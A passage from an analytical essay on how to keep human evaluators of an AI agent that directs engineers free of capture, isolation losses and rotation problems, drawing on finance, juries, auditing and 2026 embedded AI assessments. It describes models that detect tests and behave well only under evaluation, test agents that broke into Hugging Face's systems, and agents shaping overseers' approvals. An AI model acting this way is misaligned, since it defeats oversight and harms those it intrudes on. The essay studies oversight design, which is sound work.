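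If Vaughan is right about the mechanism, evaluators who were not present for each small step have an advantage over the engineers, as long as they judge the software by the original standard rather than by what the engineers now expect.

### Cultural capture

Evaluators can also absorb the norms of the people they judge. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. It is usually explained by money and the prospect of a job. Kwak (2014), a law professor, argues in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* that banks also benefited from subtler pressures on their regulators. People more readily adopt the views of those they see as members of their own group, look up to, or know socially. Kwak calls the result cultural capture.

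His evidence for these tendencies comes mostly from experiments on other people. Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although the army had assigned them to platoons at random. In another study, participants offered more money to people whom the researchers labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, even though the labels were effectively random. Supermarket cashiers' speed depended on how productive the colleagues sitting behind them were, but only if their shifts overlapped enough. None of these studies measures a regulator's decision.

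Kwak tells a story from banking that bears on embedded evaluators. In 2010, staff setting up a new consumer protection agency visited a large financial institution. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied, and said they worked for the bank's regulator, which typically stationed staff at large institutions.

The main criticism of cultural capture is that nobody can show it happening. Regulators who agreed with the banks may simply have found their arguments convincing, as many economists did. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, concedes this because regulatory decisions always have several causes, but he thinks cultural capture is occasionally obvious. His example is an email from an official at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, during its investigation of Goldman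 Sachs. The official was sympathetic to people accused of securities offences, whom he saw as "good people who have done one bad thing". A colleague wanted to pursue the bank's senior executives, but the agency did not. Kwak admits he can't judge whether it would have won a case against them.

Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*, tried to measure the effect by surveying staff at the two Dutch institutions that supervise finance. They asked, for example, whether criticism of the financial sector felt like a personal insult. Supervisors who had worked in finance for longer identified with it more, though the correlation was only 0.17, so years in the industry accounted for about 3% of the variation. Those who identified with it more also reported doing their jobs slightly worse, but this link disappeared among people who identified strongly with being a supervisor.

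Respondents rated their own performance as they thought their boss would, and the questions were about completing duties, not leniency towards banks. So the survey shows that supervisors can come to identify with an industry, but is weak evidence that this changes their decisions. The finding about professional identity fits Kwak's contrast with the US Environmental Protection Agency. People often join that agency because they want to protect the environment, and it has a reputation for resisting the industries it regulates.

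An AI agent can't offer an evaluator a job or belong to her social circle, but the engineers it directs may share her training and eat lunch with her, and she may admire their skill. If she starts to say "we" when she talks about the team, she may give the team's release the benefit of the doubt, even if she never thinks about the agent. Kwak expects these pressures to be strongest when a question is complex and officials have little capacity to study it, which fairly describes judging whether an AI agent is safe.

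### The New York Fed's supervisors

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises some of the largest US banks. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, invited David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study the New York Fed's own conduct before the financial crisis, as Beim (2014) told a Senate committee. According to the report, quoted in a ProPublica investigation reprinted by PropertyCasualty360 (2014), a number of people at the New York Fed believed that supervisors had shown the banks "excessive deference" and had therefore been less aggressive in finding problems and less forceful in following them up.

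One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Examiners are usually posted to a bank for much longer than three weeks. Beim put the remark in a footnote and refused when senior officers asked him to remove it. He later said they gave no argument and were embarrassed.

Beim's report attributes the failure more to a culture "too risk-averse" to respond quickly to new problems than to friendships with bankers. In such a workplace, a supervisor who suspects something but can't yet prove it may find it safer to keep quiet. The officers had asked for a frank account, and their request to remove its frankest sentence is a small example of the same pressure.

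The report relies largely on supervisors' opinions of their own institution after a disaster, when everyone knew which questions somebody should have asked. One person's remark about capture isn't evidence of how common it was. The report also doesn't compare these supervisors with a bolder group, so it can't show how much deference contributed to the crisis. It is still useful evidence about norms, because colleagues can observe deference that a bank's accounts would not reveal.

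### Judgement that weakens with use

Norms affect which faults engineers report, but engineers may also get worse at noticing faults the longer they work with the agent. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. An agent that seldom needs correcting gives its user little practice in correcting it. It also produces more than she can read and keeps asking for permission, so she gets used to approving requests without looking closely. When something unusual goes wrong, she no longer knows the work well enough to step in. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

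Mitchell and colleagues add that training can make the problem worse. If developers treat users' approvals as a sign of success, a tired user's quick "yes" rewards whatever made approval easy, such as a confident summary she could skim. The next version of the agent then writes more of those summaries, which would be trained influence, and she reads even less carefully.

The work is a position paper with no experiment of its own, and its sources support some steps of the argument better than others. Decades of research support the claim that people accept automated suggestions too readily. Mitchell and colleagues also claim that sustained use of AI weakens people's thinking, and they cite studies of several kinds of automation. One of these, which they call initial evidence, recorded lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Those people may only have been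 thinking less hard while they had help, without losing the ability to manage on their own. The evidence on AI agents in particular comes from developers' accounts of their own experience and a few early studies of coding. Their slogan, "oversight degrades the overseer", therefore goes beyond what anyone has yet shown about agents.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize while its plan is still unfolding. That is a reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people won't adapt.

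Mitchell and colleagues write about people who both use an agent and oversee it. One of their remedies is role separation, which means that overseers should not benefit from the output they approve. The hospital company's evaluators already meet that condition, and they don't spend their days approving the agent's requests. Much of the argument therefore doesn't apply to them, but it does apply to the engineers, whose reports they rely on. Suppose last year's release had 10 serious faults and the engineers found 8 of them. This year's has 12, but the engineers have come to rely on the agent's code reviews and find only 6. The evaluators see fewer reports and conclude that the software is getting better, even though it has more faults.

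## What does isolating evaluators prevent, and what does it cost?

Isolating evaluators from workers protects the evaluators from the workers' mistaken opinions of the agent, but it also keeps them from hearing the workers' warnings. Isolation can range from the contact bar alone to giving evaluators only the finished product. Each row of the table adds to the restrictions in the rows above it.

| Evaluators have no contact with | What this closes | What still reaches them | What they lose |
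| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent | The agent's own messages | Workers' conversation, documents, reputation and norms | The agent's reasons for its decisions |
| The workers | Conversation with workers | Documents, and the reputation and norms they pick up from other staff | Warnings that nobody wrote down, and answers to questions |
| The workplace | Most of the effect of reputation and norms | Documents the company sends, and the agent's reputation outside the company | A view of how people actually work |
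| Anything but the finished product | Documents | Public reputation, and anything the agent had workers put in the product | Fault records, near misses and the reasons for design choices |

Suppose an engineer knows that hospital software double-books nurses on some overnight shifts. If the contact bar is the only rule, she can tell an evaluator about it at lunch. If evaluators may not talk to workers, they learn of the fault from her only if she files a report and they read it. If they can see only the software, they have to find the fault themselves. If it affects one overnight shift in 2,000, they would have to simulate about 6,000 overnight shifts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, whereas with her tip they could test for it directly.

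Even the arrangement in the last row leaves the agent some influence over the evaluators. The agent still decides what the engineers build, and it may have drafted the help pages or the comments in the code. A comment saying that a function has been thoroughly tested is very close to a message from the agent, so a company that gives evaluators the source code has to decide whether the bar on contact covers such comments.

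### A sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with one human operator, who reads its output and types in its rewards. The agent works in episodes and tries to maximize only the rewards of the current one. The operator can leave only by ending the episode, so nothing the agent says reaches the outside world until the episode is over. The agent therefore has nothing to gain from power or allies outside.

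The operator inside the sealed room is the evaluator, so the room does not separate the agent from its evaluator. The agent has a strong incentive to please or deceive him, and the seal protects only the people outside. After he leaves, he may repeat his opinions to colleagues. That influence would be accidental, since the agent gains nothing from it, but a company that wanted an independent verdict would still need evaluators who had never been in the room and did not rely on him.

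The proof assumes that the room does not leak during an episode and that the agent learns the right explanation of its rewards. The agent might instead settle on an explanation in which rewards depend on later events outside the room, since this could fit its experience equally well. It would then try to influence those events. Cohen and colleagues therefore make the agent favour explanations that take little memory to compute. They assume that explanations involving later outside events need more memory because they must also represent the outside world. They also assume that the true explanation is among those the agent considers. Even under these assumptions, the guarantee covers only the long run, and the algorithm as written would need far too much computing power to use.

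A managing agent could not work in this room because its instructions have to leave the room while the episode is still running. The company could also put the engineers in the room, but only for tasks they could finish before going home.

### When isolation weakens the tests

In the earlier model of the evaluators' opinion, cutting b, the monthly pull of the engineers' talk, from 0.1 to 0.02 lowers the settled view from 0.70 to 0.57. This assumes that g, the pull of the evaluators' own tests, stays at 0.1. But evaluators who can't ask engineers where the software is fragile will probably design worse tests. If g falls to 0.03, the view settles at

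(0.02 × 0.9 + 0.03 × 0.5) / (0.02 + 0.03) = 0.66.

Most of the benefit of isolation is gone. If the evaluators widen the agent's authority once their view passes 0.6, they now do so in the twentieth month instead of the fourth. To keep their view from ever passing 0.6, g must stay at or above 0.06, which is three times b. If g falls to 0.02, isolation has weakened the tests as much as the talk, and the view settles at 0.70 again.

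A lost warning can do more harm than a weak test. Suppose the engineer's tip would have led the evaluators to the double-booking fault and lowered s, the view their tests support, from 0.5 to 0.2. With full contact and the other engineers as enthusiastic as ever, the evaluators would have settled at 0.55. Isolated evaluators who never hear the tip settle at 0.57, even if their tests influence them as much as before, so they are more confident in the faulty software despite hearing only a fifth as much enthusiasm.

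These numbers are invented. The nearest evidence on what isolation really does comes from professions that separated people for similar reasons.

### Stock analysts and investment bankers

Stock analysts at investment banks advise investors on which shares to buy, while bankers at the same firms earn fees from the companies the analysts cover. After share prices collapsed in the early 2000s, investigators found emails in which analysts disparaged stocks they were recommending in public. In a settlement with US regulators in April 2003, ten large firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion and to separate their analysts from their bankers. Bankers could no longer influence analysts' pay or which companies the analysts covered. Analysts stopped joining sales pitches, and someone from the firm's legal or compliance staff had to be present for some of the remaining conversations between the two groups.

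*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira, Wang and Zach, 2009) compares analysts' ratings before and after the reforms. Before the reforms, analysts were more likely to be optimistic about companies that did banking business with their own firm. That link disappeared afterward, although these analysts were still reluctant to issue pessimistic ratings. Optimistic ratings became rarer and more informative, while neutral and pessimistic ones became more common and less informative. Overall, ratings became less informative.

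The result is consistent with separation reducing bias while losing some information, but it can't establish how much separation contributed, because the settlement changed analysts' pay and their contacts at the same time. Many banks also moved from five rating levels to three, which by itself discards information. The hospital company could well lose more information from separation than the banks did, because the engineers are the evaluators' main source on the software, whereas the bankers were not the analysts' main source on whether a company was any good.

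The settlement also left the firms with a reason to evade it. In 2014 FINRA, the industry's own regulator, fined ten firms a total of $43.5 million for using analysts to help win work on a planned share sale by Toys "R" Us. A rule against contact with evaluators has the same weakness if the agent it restricts still gains from a favourable verdict.

### Sequestered juries

A sequestered jury lives under guard, usually in a hotel, away from news and talk about the case. A 1999 review of 44 tests by Steblay and colleagues gives some support for this practice. People who had seen damaging publicity about a defendant were more likely to judge him guilty. How much sequestration helps is hard to measure, because judges reserve it for unusually publicized trials, and comparing those verdicts with others would reveal little.

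Isolation would make evaluators depend on whoever brings their documents and answers their questions, and that person may take direction from the agent. The jurors in O. J. Simpson's 1995 murder trial were sequestered for about 265 days. When the judge removed three of the deputies guarding them, thirteen jurors refused to hear testimony in protest. They seem to have grown attached to some of the few people they still saw.

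Jurors can do their job in isolation because lawyers for two opposing sides look for witnesses and question them in front of the jury. Evaluators who receive a folder from the company have nobody doing this for them, so juries are a poor precedent for isolating evaluators unless the company also pays somebody to investigate.

### The case for moving evaluators in

Some AI safety organizations want to give evaluators more access instead of isolating them. Apollo Research, a lab that tests whether AI models deceive their developers, warns that a deceptive model that can recognize a test could behave well under evaluation and differently once people are using it (Apollo Research, 2026). Outside evaluators would then mistake it for a safe model. Partly for this reason, Apollo wants them to have deeper access, including to the model's internals. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) similarly argue that evaluators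 have to go beyond a model's inputs and outputs to find latent risks.

Unlike the scheduling software being tested, the agent that manages its engineers might notice when a verdict is due. If the agent takes more care in the last two weeks of each quarter, evaluators who see only the quarterly release will not find out how it usually behaves. An evaluator based in the office would be much more likely to see its usual behavior.

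Apollo Research also argues that an outside reviewer can give the public a credible answer by reading a company's sensitive records and publishing only a conclusion. It concedes that developers will always know their own training runs better than outsiders. But detecting scheming in a model takes skills that building the model does not, and evaluators who work with several companies can develop those skills in one place. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly contrasts insiders' deep knowledge with outsiders' independence. Apollo does this kind of work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its argument about tests still holds.

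AI companies began placing outside evaluators in their offices in 2026. Unlike in the arrangement with workers and evaluators, these evaluators test the models directly, with no bar on contact, and the main concern is influence from the company rather than from a model that directs its staff. The placements still show what evaluators learn by working inside a company and what they have to accept in return.

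### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. According to Reuters, the researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data, and received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit. Evaluators working from a single delivery of files might not have noticed the gaps, and would have had less opportunity to press for the missing data.

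Access also affected what METR and Redwood wrote. They said they had changed their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They added that their judgement calls reflected a worry that a harsh experience might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. They stood by their findings and said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, but emphasis and tone can still affect how worried a reader is. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

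The investigators also had more material than they could read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Isolated evaluators can't ask people questions, so they have to read more and will be tempted to let an AI system do the reading. If that system uses the same model as the managing agent, the evaluators will be relying on summaries from something very like the agent they are evaluating.

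### Anthropic's three tiers

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings without the company's editorial control. But in the negotiations that followed, Reuters reported, both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication as of 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. One measure under discussion was having company employees watch the evaluators work.

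On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes a system of three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Information for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of a risk report |
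| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which evaluators may publicly dispute | None named |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits even to METR. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices.

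Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Isolation would prevent these conversations. An employee who has noticed something odd can mention it without filing a report. But she can also pass on the office's general opinion of a model, and METR's staff will hear that opinion from many people who have been talking to one another.

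Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they are evaluating. This guards against one source of bias, but evaluators may still befriend the company's staff or gradually adopt its norms. Anthropic compared its arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors at the largest banks. The comparison is apt but not entirely reassuring, given what supervisors at the New York Fed told David Beim about deference to the banks.

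Readers of METR's reports can do little to check for such bias. Anthropic heavily redacted the November assessment, telling METR that it did so to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That may be a good reason, but it leaves readers relying on the evaluators' judgement, which makes any bias in that judgement more important. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

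### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI's evaluators would have "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* of 16 November lists the first four as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering them some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff.

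Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI, investigating whether its models try to subvert the controls on them. The team may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews with employees matter because "they tell you what you're missing". She also complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

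Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says its six-week pilot with OpenAI is not comparable to employee-level access. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. It takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused. It will also give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the people who oversee the company will see more than the public does.

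OpenAI also bars Apollo from publishing information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). There is a sensible case for this rule, since it keeps gossip out of the published report. An evaluator who has to prove what an engineer told her will also find out whether the engineer had only heard it in a briefing.

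But the rule only covers what evaluators publish. If a dozen enthusiastic employees have made them more confident, that confidence can still affect which tests they run and when they stop looking. OpenAI also has an interest in which statements it attests to. Suppose Apollo learns ten things from employees that it cannot prove, six of them favourable to OpenAI and four unfavourable. If OpenAI attests to all six favourable statements and one of the unfavourable ones, 86% of the published statements are favourable instead of 60%. Apollo may say that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions, which at least tells readers that something is missing.

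The four assessors are not equally independent either. Goodfire will study the internals of OpenAI's models mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that METR's assessment will be less extensive than the one METR proposed.

By early December Apollo was complaining in public. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale thought the limits on Apollo's access could prevent it from reaching a definitive finding.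 An evaluator can therefore work inside the company, have lunch with the staff every day and be exposed to most of their influence, yet still be unable to see the records she needs.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also lose information if workers are afraid to talk to them. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable to humans.

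In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni present the case against them mainly by answering accusations about a leak to the news site The Information, improper dealings with outsiders, Wang's access to an executive's email, and a memo shared at board level. They deny the leak. Korbak and Balesni say they followed the company's norms at the time, Korbak in the Hugging Face investigation, for which OpenAI was still writing its policies, and Balesni in his work with other companies. Wang writes that she had permission to use the email account for recruiting, had asked for the access to end, and, when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, reported it within minutes. They say nobody at OpenAI ever raised the memo with them.

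Their letter isn't enough to establish whether OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals. A company may legitimately dismiss people who share confidential material, and employees can sincerely misjudge what their jobs allow. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) treats the dismissals as evidence of the risks of self-policing, but he helps AI whistleblowers and is not neutral.

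The letter's warning about the effect on colleagues does not depend on who was right. Korbak and colleagues argue that if conduct that seemed normal last month can now end in dismissal, everyone has to guess what is allowed. They asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. They don't measure how many people have become more cautious, but the danger is plausible, and fear would silence some people more than others. Suppose 4 of the 12 hospital software engineers have serious worries. If 3 of them keep quiet and the other 8 engineers talk as before, only one in nine of the engineers the evaluators hear from will be worried, instead of one in three. An agent that can recommend dismissals, as Luna did at Andon Market, could have this effect without intending to.

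### Private interviews, written questions and separate teams

A company can let evaluators talk to workers without letting them mingle all day, for example through private interviews, which METR proposed to AI developers the day before Anthropic announced its terms. An engineer who speaks without her manager present has less to fear, so evaluators are more likely to hear unwelcome facts. But if the agent has told her that a fault is fixed and she believes it, she will repeat it just as confidently in private, so evaluators still have to ask what she saw for herself.

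Privacy is also hard to protect in a small team. If only two engineers work overnight shifts, a finding about overnight shifts points to one of them. A rule like OpenAI's makes this worse, because asking the company to confirm a statement may reveal who made it.

Written questions leave a record of what someone claimed and remove the chance to win evaluators over in person. But an engineer may ask the agent to help draft her answer. The agent's wording would then reach its evaluators despite the ban on contact, so the company would have to forbid this. Written answers also make it harder to follow up on a hesitation, and evaluators can only ask about things they have thought of. In its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR read existing internal documents, sent written questions and interviewed key employees. Using all three methods lets evaluators check an interview against a document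 written before the review began. METR also tried to mark each conclusion that drew on nonpublic evidence.

Evaluators also have information to protect during these exchanges. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of held-out test sets, which lose their value if the developer sees them. An evaluator who asks five questions about shifts when the clocks change has shown the engineers what she plans to test. The agent may then have them fix that case and leave similar ones alone, simply because it is now the most urgent task.

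The most promising compromise is probably to have one team gather facts and another give the verdict. US administrative law requires something similar in many formal hearings, where officials who investigate or prosecute a case may not help decide it. At the hospital software company, fact-gatherers would interview engineers, look through the fault records and run tests. The judges would read the file and send back written questions, but would never meet the engineers.

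In the opinion model, this keeps the tests strong and weakens the engineers' influence on the judges. The fact-gatherers hear everything the engineers say, so their view settles at 0.70, but they also learn where to look, so g stays at 0.1. If the judges are only slightly influenced by the fact-gatherers' view (b = 0.02), they settle at 0.53, which is better than the 0.66 of isolated evaluators with weak tests. If the judges trust the fact-gatherers as close colleagues (b = 0.1), they settle at 0.60, the threshold for widening the agent's authority.

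The benefit depends on what goes into the file. A summary that calls the release "broadly ready" passes on the fact-gatherers' opinion, which the engineers and the agent have already influenced. The judges would do better with the rosters, the test results, the engineers' exact words and a note of who saw what. This material takes longer to read. A company with only three evaluators would also have to hire more people or leave the verdict to one of them.

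## When does rotating evaluators help?

Rotation means replacing evaluators after a fixed term. It might protect a verdict in two ways. It could remove evaluators before they absorb the workers' opinions, which requires very short terms. It could also make evaluators more careful while they serve, because they expect a successor to check their work. This can work with longer terms, but only if the successor is able to check the work she inherits.

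### How short would a term have to be?

In the earlier model of the evaluators' opinion, suppose again that the engineers are enthusiastic (w = 0.9), the tests are inconclusive (s = 0.5), and talk and tests influence the evaluators equally (b = g = 0.1). Evaluators who start at 0.5 reach 0.57 after two months, 0.65 after six and 0.70 after twenty-four. About three quarters of the drift happens in the first six months, so a company that replaces its evaluators every two years replaces them long after their view has settled. To keep them from passing 0.6, where they widen the agent's authority, it would have to replace them every three months.

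This assumes that each new evaluator starts at 0.5. More likely, she reads her predecessor's reports and talks with her at length. If she starts halfway between 0.5 and her predecessor's six-month view, six more months bring her to 0.67, so she ends up more favourable than the person she replaced. Even two-month terms then fail. The first evaluator leaves at 0.57, the second at just under 0.60 and the third at just over it, so the agent gets its wider authority in the sixth month instead of the fourth.

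The handover file therefore matters about as much as the length of the term. Like the file that fact-gatherers pass to judges, it should contain records, test results and a list of unanswered questions, but no opinions. Even this file reflects some of the predecessor's judgement. If she never tested a shift on a night when the clocks change, her successor may not think of it either.

*Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence*, staff guidance from the US markets regulator, the SEC, allows a partner who has rotated off an audit to have limited discussions with the audit team, but only about historical accounting and auditing issues. Similarly, an evaluator who has rotated off could explain how she ran an earlier test without giving her opinion of the agent.

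Short terms also give the tests less time to change an evaluator's view. Suppose the tests support a view of only 0.2, and what the engineers say has little influence (b = 0.02). An evaluator who starts at 0.5 would eventually settle at 0.32, but if she leaves after two months, she will only have reached 0.46.

### Expecting a successor

The best evidence that rotation changes behaviour comes from a bank in Argentina. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010), in *Information and incentives inside the firm*, found that loan officers there reported more bad news, and did so more accurately, when they expected to hand their borrowers to someone else.

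The working paper by Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008) covers 1,248 firms and 100 bank loan officers. Each officer recommended how much to lend to a firm and also rated, every month, how likely the firm was to repay, so a bad rating reflected on her own lending. The bank's policy was that an officer should keep a firm for no more than three years, and an officer who still had a firm at month 34 had a 58% chance of losing it within the next three months. To separate changes in an officer's candour from changes in a firm's health, the researchers compared her ratings with those that other banks gave the same firm in the same month.

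At the end of the second year, when a change of officer was unlikely, firms that officers rated 2 were no more likely to default than firms they rated 1 (the best rating), after allowing for the other banks' ratings. A year later, when a change was imminent, firms rated 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default. Ratings that a computer produced from accounts and repayment records showed no such pattern. Officers who ended up keeping their firms had also become more candid, so the prospect of a successor was enough to change how officers rated firms.

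The effects on officers' careers may explain why. An officer who downgraded a firm in the third year went on to manage 15% fewer firms. If she kept quiet and her successor exposed the problem, the damage was two to four times as large. If exposure damages her career three times as much as reporting the problem herself, an officer who cares only about her career should report it once she thinks exposure is more than one-third likely.

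The hospital software company's evaluators did not build the software, so they have less to hide than the loan officers did. But an evaluator who voted in March to widen the agent's authority has a similar reason to play down a fault she finds in June. Knowing that a successor will replace her might make her report it, or it might make her wait, since the officers' ratings were least informative in the middle of the three years. Hertzberg and colleagues could not tell whether a shorter term would have worked better, and they found no effect on the oldest quarter of officers, whose reputations were presumably secure.

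Their result also depended on successors being free to report bad news. A new officer did not harm her own career by downgrading a firm in her first six months. If an evaluator expects her successor to spend the first few weeks with the same twelve enthusiastic engineers, she has more reason to worry about looking too harsh than too generous, and rotation would make her more lenient.

### When a successor cannot check

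Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, found the opposite effect at an Indian bank that also moved its loan officers after about three years. The officers lent to farmers, and every loan was due in a single payment after twelve months, so an officer near the end of her term knew that somebody else would collect the money. Loans from the last six months of her expected term were 10% more likely to default than her earlier loans. The increase was 18% for loans from the last three months and 22% for loans from the last month.

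Loans that an officer expected to hand over also did worse when she stayed on after all. This suggests that she had chosen the borrowers less carefully, and that disruption at the handover was not the cause. The farmers kept no accounts and paid no taxes, so if a loan went bad, the bank could not tell whether to blame the officer who made it, the officer who collected it or the weather.

The bank did have records of earlier defaults, which any successor could look up. Officers near the end of their terms became less likely to lend to people who had defaulted, even as they became less careful about things a successor could not check.

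An evaluator makes both kinds of judgement. Her successor can rerun the 6,000 simulated overnight shifts that she reports the software passed, but can't easily tell whether she thought hard before reporting that the agent would behave sensibly with wider authority. By the earlier arithmetic, an evaluator who thinks exposure unlikely has little to gain from admitting a doubt. Rotation will probably improve the test results more than it improves the judgement about authority, which the owners need most.

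### What happened when auditors rotated

Auditors resemble evaluators more than loan officers do, because they judge accounts that somebody else prepared. The CEAOB, the joint committee of the EU's national regulators, says rotation is meant to counter the "familiarity threat", while the SEC wants a "fresh look" at the company.

| | Lead partner | Other partners on the audit | Audit firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
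| United States | 5 years on, 5 off | 7 years on, 2 off | No limit |
| European Union | 7 years on, 3 off | The same for other key partners | 10 years, with some extensions |

In the US, the five-year limit also applies to the "concurring" partner, who reviews the lead partner's work. A partner who moves to another audit firm and keeps the same client doesn't get a new five years, because she would bring the relationship with her. The EU limits cover listed companies, banks and insurers. Better Regulation's *Article 17 Duration of the audit engagement* reproduces the ten-year limit on firms, which member states may shorten. Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance* sets out the seven-year limit on partners and the extension of up to two years available to firms in exceptional cases.

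The US rules on auditor independence are under review. *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* (Ho, 2026) reports that the SEC's chief accountant denied in June that he meant to weaken them. According to the Center for Audit Quality's *AIA Conversation with SEC Leaders*, the agency would not propose new rules before 2027.

The largest US study, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* by Gipper, Hail and Leuz, found little benefit from changing partners. It used confidential data from the US audit regulator for 2008–2014. CPA Practice Advisor (2020) gives the sample as 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms, with 2,385 mandatory changes of partner. On average, audit quality did not decline as partners stayed longer, and there was little sign that new partners brought a fresh look. New partners did work more hours for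 lower fees at first, which suggests they had a lot to learn.

Companies announced more corrections to past accounts in the first two years after a change of partner. This could mean that new partners were finding their predecessors' mistakes, which is what rotation is for. But according to CPA Practice Advisor, a smaller study of 171 partner changes by Matthew Sherwood, Huimin Li and colleagues found no material improvement afterwards and some evidence of more misstatements in the first year or years.

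Evidence from China is more favourable. Clive Lennox and colleagues reported in 2014 that auditors there made more corrections to companies' draft accounts in a departing partner's last year and in a new partner's first year. One would expect this if departing partners feared a successor's scrutiny and new partners took a fresh look at the accounts. The improvement was concentrated around the change, as it was among the Argentine loan officers.

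The US result is weaker evidence against rotating evaluators than it appears. The law already removes lead partners after five years, so the study could not observe audit quality in, say, a partner's twelfth year. And when a partner leaves, the audit firm, the junior staff and the files remain. Gipper and colleagues found that firms prepared for the change through "shadowing", in which the next partner got involved before the current one left. Shadowing probably prevents mistakes, but it also gives the outgoing partner time to pass on her opinions.

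Replacing the whole audit firm is a more complete break than replacing the partner, but it is also more expensive. *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, a 2017 working paper by Gipper, Hail and Leuz, found that changing firms, or changing partners ahead of schedule, was more disruptive than a mandatory change of partner. In Italy, which introduced mandatory firm rotation in the 1970s, Mara Cameran and colleagues found in 2015 that the quality of reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than later in an auditor's term.

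### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Inspectors who work at the site they inspect are a closer comparison for embedded evaluators. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, rotates the lead examiners of large banks about every five years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at every operating US nuclear plant and normally limits them to seven years at one site.

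Both limits are far longer than would be best under the opinion model, and one New York Fed supervisor thought he had seen capture begin within three weeks. The limits make more sense as a compromise between rotating evaluators early and giving them time to learn a bank or a reactor. An agency that applies the same limit everywhere has no comparison group, so it is hard to know whether the limits are the right length.

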